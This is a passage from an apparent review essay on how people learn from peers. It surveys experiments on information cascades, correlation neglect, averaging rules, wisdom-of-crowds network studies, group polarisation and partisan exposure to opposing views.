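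The way agents obtain their arguments explains much of this loss. An agent who favours the wrong answer is as likely to produce a strong argument as one who favours the right answer. The arguments therefore give no information about the truth beyond who happens to speak, and early speakers can sway the whole group. In NormAN, by contrast, the true state of the world determines which arguments exist. Baccini and colleagues' result applies to debates in which a false claim is as easy to argue for as a true one, and we can infer little from it about discussions where the true claim has better evidence.

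Bias made small groups somewhat more accurate after discussion, but only because it stopped agents from changing their minds and so preserved more of the correct majorities the groups began with. It did not noticeably affect the accuracy of large groups, but it often split them into two extreme camps. *How opinions get more extreme in an age of information abundance* (2023) similarly finds that confirmation bias alone can make attitudes extreme even when agents consult plentiful, unbiased information.

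Groups did better than unbiased ones when the agents who started out right were more strongly biased than those who started out wrong, and worse when the reverse was true. In one experiment with groups of 11, discussion made correct majorities more common than before, but only when the agents who started out right were extremely biased and the others hardly at all. Before the discussion, however, nobody in the group knows which agents are right.

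## Laboratory experiments on how individuals learn from peers

Every simulation assumes a rule for how agents respond to one another. Since the 1990s, economists have used laboratory experiments to find out which rules people follow. In a typical task, participants guess which of two urns the experimenter is drawing coloured balls from, and earn money for being right. The experimenter tells them how reliable each ball is as a signal, so researchers can calculate what a full Bayesian agent would do and see in which direction people deviate.

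### Cascades with real people

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory of cascades. Six people took turns privately drawing a ball from an urn and telling the others which of two urns they thought it came from. Each ball indicated the correct urn two-thirds of the time. A cascade formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made it rational to ignore one's own ball. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and also saw substantial cascades when they rewarded people for conforming.

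In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues note that Anderson and Holt's participants went against a cascade more than a quarter of the time when their own ball contradicted it, and nearly 5% of the time even when their ball agreed with it. Because people sometimes deviate, each choice reveals something about that person's ball, whereas in the theory a person who joins a cascade reveals nothing. With rates rounded to 25% and 5%, a person breaks a correct cascade with probability 0.12 and a wrong one with probability 0.18, so a single break should divide an observer's odds that the cascade is correct by about 1.6. Each person who conforms multiplies those odds by only 1.08, but nine in a row double them.

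Goeree and colleagues ran longer sequences of 20 or 40 people. Of the 116 sequences with 40 people, only eight contained a cascade that formed and then survived to the end. In the others, cascades broke and new ones often formed. Whoever broke a cascade held a contrary ball 84% of the time, and when a cascade gave way to its opposite, the change was more often from wrong to right than the reverse. They explain this with a model in which people choose with some randomness, make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more, and expect the same of others. In that model beliefs eventually converge on the truth, so the permanent wrong herds in the theory depend on its assumption that people never make mistakes.

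### How far people overweight their own signals

People may break a cascade by random mistake or because they trust their own signal too much. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 cascade experiments to measure the second possibility. For each combination of earlier guesses and private signal, he estimated how often the signal was wrong. People who learn perfectly from others should abandon their signal as soon as it is more likely wrong than right. The average player did so only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. Most players lost money by sticking with their own signal when following others would have earned them more.

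This method takes the mistakes of earlier players into account, so the unreliability of others can't explain why people cling to their own signals. But Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found a flaw in it. Weizsäcker estimated the reliability of private signals from how often they were right in the data, whereas the players knew the true reliability because the experimenters had announced it. When each situation is repeated only a few times, the two can differ a good deal. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues applied the method to simulated players who understood their information correctly but chose with some randomness. The method made even these players appear to cling to their signals. They then redid the calculation with the true reliabilities and a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions.

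| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of one's signal being wrong at which half of players abandon it | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Share choosing well where others' guesses should override the signal | 44% | 60% |

The bias remains after the correction but is smaller. A threshold of 0.61 fits someone who weighs others' guesses correctly but treats their own 67% signal as a 76% one. It also fits someone who values their own signal correctly but gives others' guesses too little weight, and the two explanations can't be distinguished from the guesses alone. Players lost a modest amount, earning 87% of the most they could have earned where they should have followed others and 93% where they should have followed their own signal. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also cite one of their own experiments, with almost 20,000 observations, in which the bias nearly disappeared.

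Players in these games have to work out what a guess reveals about a hidden ball, which is hard. Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026) removed that difficulty in a laboratory experiment in Chennai, reported in *Not Learning from Others*. Participants guessed the contents of an urn after seeing some balls they had drawn and some a teammate had drawn. They gave less weight to the teammate's balls than to their own, even when they watched the teammate draw them. Distrust and difficult inference can't easily explain this, so people seem to give extra weight to information simply because they produced it.

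### Reports that share a source

People can also give their peers' reports too much weight, by double counting information when several reports draw on the same source. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked people to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate of equal quality. One group saw all four estimates. In one task these were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75.

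The other group saw computer A's estimate and three averages: A with B, A with C, and A with D. In the same task these messages were 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Since A's estimate was 12 and its average with B's was 10.5, B's estimate must have been 9. The same calculation gives 10 for C and 0 for D, so the best guess is still 7.75. Someone who averages the four messages without this correction gets 9.88. That gives A's estimate a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%, much as a newspaper reader would overweight a press agency whose story several papers had reprinted. Over many tasks, this method makes the average squared error 1.75 times as large as that of the best guess. In this task the true number was 10, so the uncorrected average was nearly right, which suggests that it would be hard to learn from experience that the method is bad.

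Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant's guess on a scale where 0 is the best guess and 1 is the naive one. The median was 0.68 among those who saw the averages and 0.05 among those who saw the independent estimates. Most people scored close to 0 or close to 1, and those who did better on tests of cognitive skill were more likely to score close to 0. Paying people more for accuracy barely helped, leaving the median at 0.65.

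People could subtract the repeated information once they noticed it, so the arithmetic wasn't the obstacle. With only two messages to combine, median neglect fell to 0. Neglect came back when people saw more messages but had to do the same calculations. When the same people did both versions of the task, which drew their attention to the difference between them, the vast majority gave the right answer. These results agree with Hahn's suggestion that richer conversation would reduce double counting, if it makes the shared source easier to see.

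### When learning from others does harm

In that experiment, computers passed on the messages, and everyone knew what the computers did. In social learning the intermediaries are people, who may be double counting. *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2018) studies this case with a game. Each player saw a private whole number, which could be negative, and had to announce the sum of that number and the private numbers of everyone who had moved earlier. Players earned more the closer their announcement was to the true sum. They needed no probability theory, only an understanding of what earlier players had already included.

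When players moved one at a time, the correct strategy was to add their own number to the last announcement. About 75% did this. Most of the others counted earlier numbers more than once, and players who followed the correct strategy inherited these errors because they relied on the previous announcement. Players still earned 76% of the maximum, compared with the 71% they would have earned by announcing only their own number.

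The game becomes harder when four players move at the same time. Suppose the first four announce 2, −1, 3 and 1, which add up to 5. The next four hold 1, 0, −2 and 4, and each adds 5 to their own number, so they announce 6, 5, 3 and 9. These announcements add up to 23, but the eight private numbers add up to only 8, because the 23 counts the first four numbers four times. A player in the third group must therefore subtract three times 5 from 23 before adding their own number, whereas a player who simply adds up all eight announcements starts from 28 instead of 8.

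Eyster and colleagues call the subtraction anti-imitation. Players did it in about 35% of cases in the third period, where it was easiest to see, and in about 10% of cases later. In most games the announcements ended up about ten times as far from zero as they should have been. Players would have earned much more by announcing their own number and ignoring the rest. Eyster and colleagues believe theirs was the first experiment in which the chance to learn from others hurt people on average.

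The four-at-a-time game resembles ordinary situations. Doctors all choose treatments during the same year, after seeing what their colleagues did the year before, and passengers rate an airline after reading last month's ratings. If yesterday's reviews of a restaurant were all excellent and today's reviewers have read them, a merely good review today is a bad sign about the restaurant.

People therefore give too little weight to a single report from someone else and too much to repeated versions of it. Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, found both errors in one study, where participants neglected correlation almost completely and also undervalued pooled information about others' actions. The same person can make both errors. Suppose one person has a 60% signal and nine others copy that person's guess. Starting from even odds, an observer should assign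 the ten guesses a combined likelihood ratio of 1.5 and reach a belief of 0.60. A cautious observer who instead gives each guess a ratio of 1.2 reaches only 0.55 after the first guess but 0.86 after all ten.

### Averaging and following the majority

Economists have a simple candidate for the rule people use instead of Bayes' rule. In a model the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, people replace their belief in every round with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' latest beliefs. When people announce only a guess, not how strongly they believe it, the matching rule is to go with the majority of the latest guesses, including their own. A simplified Bayesian agent would follow this majority rule if it treated each latest guess as a new and equally reliable signal and forgot everything earlier.

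Averaging gives well-connected people too much influence. Suppose one person is linked to four others who are linked to nobody else, and everybody gives equal weight to each belief they see, including their own. The group will settle on a weighted average, with 38% of the weight on the central person's starting belief and 15% on each of the others'. If all five started with equally good evidence, each belief should get 20%.

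Following the majority can also make mistakes permanent. If three mutual friends all start with the wrong guess and each has one other acquaintance, each friend sees three wrong guesses, counting their own, and at most one right one, so they never change. A fully Bayesian agent in the same position might infer from the acquaintance's repeated disagreement that there was evidence elsewhere in the network.

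Bayesian and averaging models predict the same guesses in many networks, so experiments that test them need networks where their predictions differ. Syngjoo Choi, Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv ran the earliest of these experiments, on networks of three people who guessed repeatedly while seeing their neighbours' guesses. They fitted a single model to everyone, in which people reason as Bayesians but make mistakes, especially when a mistake loses them little. The model accounted well for behaviour in a variety of networks. However, a model that allows mistakes can fit a fairly wide range of behaviour, and the researchers did not classify individuals as Bayesians or averagers.

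Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel (2020) found that the majority rule matched more individual decisions than Bayes' rule did, but both rules predicted the group's eventual consensus correctly only 25–30% of the time. Telling participants more about the shape of the network changed how often they were right, which shouldn't happen if people just count the latest guesses. Participants discounted neighbours whose information overlapped, though more crudely than a full Bayesian agent would.

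Arun Chandrasekhar, Horacio Larreguy and Juan Pablo Xandri (2020) estimated the shares of Bayesians and majority followers among 665 people in Indian villages and 350 students at a university in Mexico City. Their model allowed Bayesians to be unsure how many others were Bayesian. They estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian. Eyster and colleagues report that in an earlier version of the study, a model in which everyone followed the majority fitted best. Because the shares differ between the two populations, neither can be assumed to hold for people in general. The estimates also assign everyone to one of the two types, but Grimm and Mengel's results suggest that many people fall somewhere in between.

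### Imitation that helps

Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, found that showing people their peers' choices can help even when the choices contain nothing new, although correlation neglect suggests it would be harmful. They recruited 606 people, mostly for groups of eight that played ten games of 20 rounds each. At the start of each game, a coin toss chose an urn with either six red balls and four green or the reverse. In each round everyone guessed the urn's majority colour and then saw a new ball, which matched that colour 60% of the time. An on-screen table recorded everything a player had seen. At the end, one randomly chosen guess paid $20 if it was right and $5 if it was wrong.

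Players differed in what else they could see. The middle column gives the probability that a full Bayesian agent would be right in the last round.

| What players saw besides their own balls | Bayesian benchmark, round 20 | Players' average gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81% | |
| Others' guesses | 90% | 7.6 points |
| Others' balls | above 99% | 7.8 points |
| Others' balls and guesses | above 99% | 5.1 points |

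A full Bayesian agent would gain nothing from the guesses in the last row, because it has already seen all the evidence behind them. Players who saw them did better, however, and agreed with each other more, whereas correlation neglect or information overload would have made them do worse. The benefit was largest when neither colour led by more than 14 among the balls seen so far. In those cases, players chose the leading colour 79% of the time if they could see others' guesses and 73% if they couldn't. When one colour was further ahead, they mostly followed the balls and took little notice of one another.

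Others' guesses helped because they gave players a check on their own counting. By Bayes' rule, a lead of five balls makes the leading colour 88% likely to be right, and a lead of 14 makes it 99.7% likely. Players who saw all the balls had only to keep a running tally and name the colour that was ahead, but they often failed to. If seven other people each read the balls correctly 73% of the time and erred independently, the majority of them would be right 91% of the time. Players improved only to 79%, so either they made little use of the others' guesses or their mistakes tended to coincide.

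Agranov and colleagues fitted a model that captures this behaviour:

probability of guessing red = 1 / (1 + e^−(βS + γA))

A is +1 if another player, picked at random, guessed red in the last round and −1 if that player guessed green. S is the lead of red balls over green, divided by the total number of balls raised to the power ψ. ψ would be 0 for a Bayesian, who considers only the lead, and 1 for someone who considers only the proportion of red balls. Among players who saw everything, the estimates were 1.27 for β, 0.65 for γ and 0.63 for ψ, so the same lead persuaded them less when the total number of balls was larger.

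If red is ten balls ahead after 80 balls, Bayes' rule gives red a probability of 98%. According to the model, a player in that situation guesses red 81% of the time if everyone else guessed red in the last round, and 54% of the time if nobody else did. Imitation works in moderation, but if everyone simply copied everyone else, the balls would no longer influence anybody's guess.

The main result, a gain of 5.1 points, has a standard error of 2.8, so it falls a little short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the higher agreement between players is well above it. The setting could also have affected the comparison, because players who saw only the balls all took part online, in three sessions, whereas half the sessions for players who saw everything took place in a physical laboratory. Agranov and colleagues found no significant difference between the online and laboratory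 sessions for this second group. They also mention an experiment by Evdokimov and Garfagnini in which seeing the other player's choices made no significant difference, but its groups had only two players, so each could check their counting against only one other person's.

Agranov and colleagues also repeated two of the conditions with groups of four. When players could see all the balls and guesses, groups of eight did better than groups of four by 6.5 points. When players could see only guesses, groups of eight did no better (the difference was 0.8 points). Agranov and colleagues compare this loosely to the limit on learning speed that Harel and colleagues proved for large groups, since that limit applies to the very long run. Over 20 rounds, Bayesians who chose the most likely colour each time would gain four or five points from the larger group. The standard error on the 0.8 points is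 2.2, so the experiment can't quite exclude a gain of that size.

### Judging how reliable a peer is

In these games the experimenter announces how reliable each signal is. Outside the laboratory, people have to judge that for themselves, and one clue is how much a source has to gain from being right. In *Attention and Social Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2026) tested whether people use this clue. They paid 600 people online to decide which of two colours was more common in a grid of 225 balls, always split 115 to 110. Some earned $1.25 for each correct answer and others 5 cents. The better-paid group took longer and was right 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the other group.

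A second group of 393 people, who knew about the payments, then estimated how accurate the first group had been. Their average estimates, 62% and 56%, got the difference about right but were too low for both pay levels. Only 55% thought that the better-paid people were more accurate, while 19% thought that higher pay made no difference and 25% thought that it made people less accurate. When a better-paid person and a worse-paid person disagreed about a question, participants put more weight on the better-paid one in only about 42% of their answers.

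Participants also judged how likely a colour was after seeing both guesses. Their answers were close to what Bayes' rule gives from their own estimates of accuracy. If both earlier players chose the same colour, it was right with a probability of about 79%, but the average participant's weights imply 68%. So on average they combined the reports well enough but trusted the sources too little. Too little trust could also explain part of the overweighting of private signals in the cascade games, but not why people in Chennai discounted balls they watched a teammate draw.

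Dasaratha and He next let people study a grid themselves before they saw an earlier player's guess. Standard models of costly attention imply that people should study the grid at least as carefully when they expect a guess from a poorly paid player, who has little reason to be careful. But people who expected such a guess spent about six seconds less on the grid than those who expected one from a better-paid player. This group had also earned only 5 cents themselves in the practice rounds, so they may have got used to making less effort.

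People also judge a source by what it says. Collins, Hahn and their co-authors (2018) gave people simple claims from various sources. When a claim was unexpected, people spontaneously lowered their opinion of the source, and the less reliable they thought a source was, the less its claim moved them. Full Bayesian agents and Laputa's agents would both react this way to a single claim, and they differ only when the same source speaks again. To find out which kind of agent people resemble, an experiment would need to have one source repeat an unexpected claim several times and test whether listeners eventually become surer of the opposite.

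### What urns leave out

People who guess the colour of an urn don't care which colour it is, so these experiments can detect mistakes in reasoning but not wishful thinking. They find correlation neglect even among people who only want to be paid, which shows that double counting needs no political motive. They don't show how much more or less people double count when the answer matters to them. For example, people who dislike a news story have a reason to notice that three newspapers took it from the same agency, which people who like the story would rather overlook.

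The experimenters also remove most of the conditions under which theorists have shown that Bayesian agents can move apart. Everyone starts with the same prior because a fair coin chooses the urn. Everyone knows what each ball means, so participants can't draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence because they disagree about something else, such as whether experts are biased. Peers are anonymous and honest, and the experimenter assigns them, so homophily can't affect who learns from whom. Agreement among participants in such a game is therefore weak evidence that supporters and opponents of capital punishment would also agree.

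Money also changes the task. A wrong guess in Agranov and colleagues' experiment could cost $15 within the hour, whereas a wrong opinion about crime policy has no noticeable consequence for most voters, who may care more about agreeing with their friends than about being right. It isn't obvious whether this makes laboratory experiments overstate or understate how well people learn from peers. Eyster and colleagues accept that people may handle repetition better when listening to others than when adding up numbers. They also accept that their game may make the logic of repetition plainer than real life does, in which case their results understate how badly people handle it.

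## Experiments and field studies of groups: accuracy and polarisation after discussion

The errors that people make in urn games might cancel out in a group or reinforce one another. Researchers test this by measuring the beliefs of whole groups before and after the members learn one another's views. Most of these studies use real questions, about calories or crime for example, so researchers don't know how strong each person's evidence is and can't calculate the pooled posterior. They usually compare the groups with people who revise their answers alone. This shows whether communication helped, but not how close the group came to the best answer its members' evidence allowed.

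### Sharing estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between answers, students saw the group's average for two questions, all 12 answers for another two, and nothing for the remaining two.

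Lorenz and colleagues found that when students saw others' answers, their own answers converged, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The true answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, and students became more confident. The researchers concluded that even mild social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowds.

The students' own answers still improved on average. By the error identity, the average individual error must fall if the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, and Simon Farrell's 2011 reanalysis of the data confirmed that it did. Some of the students' extra confidence was therefore justified, but they rated it on a six-point scale from "very uncertain" to "very certain", so nobody can tell whether it rose too much. An outsider who asks the group for advice can be misled. A minister who hears 12 similar answers, for example, may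 double-count by treating them as 12 separate confirmations.

The Zurich questions were also unusual because many students got the order of magnitude wrong. The average first guess for the number of murders was 838, but the true number was 198. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured the group's error on a logarithmic scale, which put the typical guess at 174. The group's error did fall slightly when students saw the average, but this may have been luck. The typical guess was usually too low and the average much too high, so following the average moved people in the right direction.

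*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) describes the Zurich result as surprising, because earlier research had found that people who saw statistics or arguments from others became more accurate than people who didn't.

### Networks with and without a hub

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola ran a much larger experiment, published in 2017, to test whether the effect depends on the shape of the network. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes it in detail. The team recruited 1,360 people online, in groups of 40, to estimate quantities such as the calories in a plate of food or the number of sweets in a jar. Everyone answered alone, then revised twice. In 13 groups, everyone had the same number of contacts and saw the average of their contacts' answers before each revision. Another 13 groups differed only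 in that one randomly chosen member, the hub, had many more contacts than anyone else. In eight control groups, people revised without seeing anyone's answers.

| Group | Change in spread of estimates | Change in the error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | −3% | no significant change |
| Equal contacts | −43% | −10% |
| One hub, all questions | −42% | no reliable change |
| One hub, when the hub's estimate pulled towards the truth | | −43% |
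| One hub, when the hub's estimate pulled away from the truth | | +19% |

In the groups where everyone had the same number of contacts, average individual error fell by 23%, compared with 3% in the control groups. The group's average improved because people whose first answers were more accurate revised them less. It would not have changed if everyone had given others' answers the same weight. The correlation between a person's first error and the size of their revision was 0.41, and 0.25 after controlling for how far their first answer was from their contacts' average.

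For example, suppose the truth is 100, and Ruth guesses 110 and Tom 160, so their average is 135. If each moves halfway towards the other, both end at 135. If Ruth moves only 20% of the way and Tom 60%, they end at 120 and 130, and their average falls to 125.

Full Bayesian agents would behave like Ruth and Tom if they knew how good their own evidence was, because an agent with strong evidence should revise its opinion less. But people who dislike changing their minds, and happen to be better informed, would produce the same figures. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to control how much each participant knows.

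The hub in these groups resembles the royal family in Mossel and colleagues' theorem, a few people who influence everyone and can fix a whole society on a wrong answer. The experimenters told participants nothing about the network, so even a full Bayesian agent couldn't have known that one person had shaped so many of the answers. The result therefore doesn't show that the participants reasoned badly.

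Becker thinks the Zurich experiment failed to find an improvement because it was too small, and supports this with simulations based on the experiment's data. Centralisation, the degree to which influence is concentrated in a few people, has become the standard explanation for why communication sometimes harms groups. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls it the key network property for the wisdom of crowds.

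But centralisation isn't always harmful. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of centralisation depends on how the first estimates are distributed. This may be because one person's estimate is sometimes a better guide than the average. In the Zurich data, the plain average was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess only 21% of the time, so a randomly chosen hub would usually have been a better guide.

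### A network that beat full contact

In a complete network everyone sees every answer, so full Bayesian agents should do at least as well there as in any other network. But Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson (2015), in *The kind of group you want to belong to*, found in two experiments that groups did worse in complete networks than in small-world networks, where people mostly hear from near neighbours but a few long-distance links connect the whole group.

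Zollman points out that in one of these experiments both individual and collective error were lower in the small-world network. Simple averaging can't explain this either, because it predicts that complete networks will be among the best. In Laputa simulations, groups do worse when agents have more contacts, because the agents treat dependent reports as independent. The experiment therefore fits simplified Bayesian agents better than full ones. But other rules could produce the same result, for example if people who see many answers look only for the most popular one.

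The evidence on centralisation is more consistent. Zollman cites a second experiment, by Brandts, Giritligil and Weber, in which groups moved towards the first guesses of their best-connected members.

### Why some studies find harm and others find benefit

Part of the conflict arises because some researchers measure the error of the group's average and others measure the average error of its members. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, apply the error identity before and after communication and subtract:

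change in average individual error = change in error of the average + change in variance

Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 80, 120 and 160. After talking, they guess 110, 130 and 150. The group's average has moved away from the truth, from 120 to 130, and its squared error has risen from 400 to 900. But the variance of the guesses has fallen from 1,067 to 267, so the average squared error of the individuals has fallen from 1,467 to 1,167.

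Pilgrim and Becker also work out how far the average moves when people revise by averaging:

shift in the average ÷ standard deviation of first estimates = centralisation × correlation between influence and first estimate

Here, centralisation is the standard deviation of people's influence divided by its mean. Ruth has 70% of the influence and Tom 30%, so centralisation is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Tom has the higher guess but less influence, so the correlation between guess and influence is −1. The standard deviation of their guesses is 25, so their average moves by 0.4 × −1 × 25 = −10, as it did above. If everyone has equal influence, centralisation is zero and the average can't move.

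Groups tend to become more accurate after discussion when their more accurate members have more influence, and less accurate when the influence goes instead to people whose opinions happen to be close to the average. Too much influence for accurate members can also reduce accuracy, because even the best individual may be less accurate than the group as a whole.

Pilgrim and Becker then reanalysed six earlier experiments, including the Zurich one, with 2,236 trials in all, each with one group answering one question. Estimates became more alike in 90% of trials and less alike in 9%. The paper also reports that the data closely fit the first equation above, but any data must, since the equation is only arithmetic. People who revised their answers after open discussion, or after exchanging numbers in networks without a hub, were more likely to improve than get worse, even when the group's average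 got worse. In networks with a hub, when the group's average got worse, people improved no more often than expected by chance.

Good judges also benefited. Pilgrim and Becker identified them by their accuracy on other questions, because people whose first answer happens to be very accurate will probably do worse next time whatever they hear. Even the most accurate quarter were more likely to improve than get worse. Pilgrim and Becker's calculation for experts agrees with Bayes' rule. Suppose the average squared error is 1 for an expert's answer and 4 for the average answer of the rest of the group. If these errors are independent, the expert does best to give the group one-fifth of the weight, which lowers the expert's error to 0.8. Any weight below 40% helps, but giving the group half the weight is worse than ignoring it.

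### Yes-or-no questions

Discussion can make a group's vote worse even as it makes the members' estimates better. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (Becker, Guilbeault and Smith, 2021) describes a committee that must decide whether to build a piece of software or buy it for $100,000. Building would cost less. Before discussion, the members' average estimate of the cost of building is $132,500, and 60% vote against building. After discussion, the average falls to $120,000, which is closer to the true cost, but 80% vote against building. The high estimates fall but stay above $100,000, and some members whose estimates were just below that figure move towards the average and cross it.

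The majority also tends to grow when people share only their votes, because those in the minority are more likely to change their minds. If 60% of a group votes one way, that majority grows whenever minority members are more than 1.5 times as likely to switch as majority members. Becker and colleagues found this pattern in a new experiment and three older datasets, and groups that started out mostly wrong became more wrong. They advise groups that must vote to do so without conferring first, and groups that can use the average estimate to share their views.

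Bayesian agents would make majorities grow too. If 11 people each have an independent signal that is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time. If everyone joins the majority, the average member's chance of being right rises from 60% to 75%, but the vote is right no more often than before, and in a quarter of groups everyone ends up wrong. Wrong majorities can therefore grow without anyone reasoning badly, though it would be bad reasoning to keep joining majorities on the sort of question where people had reason to expect most people to be wrong.

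### Group shift after discussion

James Stoner's experiments in the 1960s started research on group shift. He asked people to advise someone facing a risky choice, such as an engineer who could leave a secure job for a better-paid one at a new company that might fail. Each person gave the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the risky option, and groups then discussed the case and agreed on an answer. Groups usually accepted lower chances of success than their members had accepted alone. Later researchers found cases in which discussion made groups more cautious, and concluded that it usually strengthens a group's existing leaning.

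Hahn describes two main explanations for group polarisation. In the persuasive-arguments account, people hear reasons they hadn't thought of, and most of these support the side the group already favours. In the social-comparison account, people want others to think well of them and adjust what they say when they learn where others stand. Some may already have held the stronger view and admit it only once they find that others share it. Daniel Isenberg reviewed the experiments in 1986 and concluded that both processes occur, with persuasive arguments usually having the larger effect.

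In 1975 Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur tried to separate the effect of thinking of reasons from that of wishing to conform, by telling people what others had chosen but not why. People shifted if they then wrote down arguments about the same case, but hardly at all if they had to write about a different one. This suggests that thinking of reasons matters more. The result is weaker evidence for a Bayesian account, because a Bayesian agent who respects its peers should learn something from their choices alone.

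A shift in opinion after discussion is rational if members bring separate evidence. If three people each have a separate 60% signal for a claim, sharing the signals should move them from 0.60 to 0.77. If all three saw the same signal, they should stay at 0.60. An experimenter could give some groups separate signals and others a shared one, and tell them which they had. Full Bayesian agents would shift only in the first case. A shift in the second case, or one beyond 0.77 in the first, would show either double counting or a wish to conform. Private answers afterwards would help to tell these apart, since the wish to conform should matter less when nobody is watching.

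The classic experiments didn't control evidence in this way, so they can't show whether groups shifted too far. Many of them also asked what someone *should* do. In NormAN, one side tends to have more evidence because strong evidence is more likely to exist for true claims than for false ones. Hahn points out that this doesn't apply to matters of taste or value, which are neither true nor false. People may still shift on such questions because they hear new reasons, but there is no pooled posterior to measure the shift against.

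Other research on estimates suggests that exchanging reasons can help. Becker cites an experiment by Navajas and colleagues in which small groups that talked gave better estimates than large crowds of people who answered alone, and participants said that hearing arguments had mattered. In a 1973 study by Gustafson and colleagues, discussion improved estimates but written feedback didn't. But the people who worked alone in that study answered only once, so the benefit of discussion may have come partly from having another chance to think.

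### Deliberative polls

Political scientists have studied discussion among citizens with deliberative polling, which James Fishkin developed. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials, bring them together for a weekend of moderated small-group discussion and sessions with experts, and then ask the same questions again. Hahn lists deliberative polls and citizens' juries among the settings where researchers have found group shift, with large changes in some and small ones in others.

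A large change of opinion need not be a group shift. In a 1994 British poll on crime, a majority at first thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime, but well under half thought so afterwards. The group crossed the middle instead of becoming more extreme. Full Bayesian agents could do either, depending on whether the briefing and the experts gave them evidence against what they already knew.

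These groups also differ from most conversations because moderators and balanced materials ensure that participants hear arguments from both sides, while people in ordinary groups mostly hear the arguments their friends know. A deliberative poll therefore provides little evidence about what happens when people discuss politics on their own. Since participants read, listen and talk, we also can't tell how much of the change came from talking.

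### Camps that see the same evidence

Public opinion can divide after everyone has watched the same event. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, give the example of the 2018 Senate hearing at which Christine Blasey Ford testified against the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh.

| | Before the hearing | After the hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Believed Ford | 32% | 45% |
| Believed Kavanaugh | 26% | 33% |
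| Unsure | 42% | 22% |

After the hearing, 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. These figures show undecided people taking sides, but not people updating in opposite directions. They fit a Bayesian account in which people already disagreed about whom to trust, as in Jern and colleagues' model of the death-penalty experiment, but they fit equally well an account in which people believed whoever was on their side. To tell the two apart, a pollster would have had to ask people before the hearing what they expected an honest witness and a dishonest one to say.

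Experiments in which opposing camps share their estimates have had more hopeful results. In 2018, Douglas Guilbeault, Becker and Centola showed about 2,400 Americans a NASA graph of Arctic sea ice and asked them to forecast its extent. Some people misread the long-term decline because the ice had increased in the most recent year shown. When liberals and conservatives saw the average forecast of a mixed group of peers, both camps became more accurate and the gap between them disappeared. The gap remained when the parties' logos appeared next to the task, and people learned less from one another when they could see their peers' political identities.

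A Bayesian agent may have good reason to give less weight to estimates from political opponents if it thinks they read climate data badly, so the effect of showing identities doesn't count against a Bayesian account. The logos are harder to explain this way because they give no information about any particular peer. People might have taken them as a sign that others' answers would be politically slanted, but it seems more likely that the logos changed how willing people were to learn.

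In two online experiments published in 2019, Becker, Ethan Porter and Centola asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions that the two parties usually answer differently, and showed participants estimates only from members of their own party. Both parties became more accurate, and the gap between them narrowed. Simulations of homophily, such as those by Stein and colleagues, would suggest the reverse. But the simulated agents choose which evidence to pass on and favour their own side, whereas in the experiments a computer passed on everybody's estimates.

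If everyone had simply averaged the estimates in their camp, each camp would have converged on its own average and the gap between the averages would not have changed. For the gap to narrow, some people's estimates must have had more influence than others'. The most likely explanation is the one from Becker's larger experiment, that people with more accurate answers revised them less. The result suggests that being grouped with like-minded people doesn't by itself make people's factual beliefs more extreme, but it doesn't show what happens when members of a party choose which stories to tell one another.

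### Changing what people see online

In an experiment published in 2018, Christopher Bail and colleagues tested whether hearing from the other side makes people's political views more moderate. They paid a random selection of American Twitter users to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent voices on the opposing side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

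Three theories predict this reaction, and the measured changes in political attitudes are compatible with all of them. Ruth, in the earlier table of repeated denials, came to take a source's statements as evidence for the opposite because she updated her belief and her trust separately. Full Bayesian agents can also move away from a message if they already think its source is wrong more often than right. People who dislike the other party can do the same if they respond to its messages by defending their own party. It would be easier to distinguish these theories if we knew how much the participants trusted the reposted sources at the start, and whether they reacted differently to facts they could check. The messages also came from prominent partisans, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to peers.

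During the 2020 American election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues worked with Meta to reduce content from like-minded sources in some users' Facebook feeds by about a third for three months. They compared these users with others whose feeds were left alone. The study, published in 2023, had more than 23,000 participants. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims.

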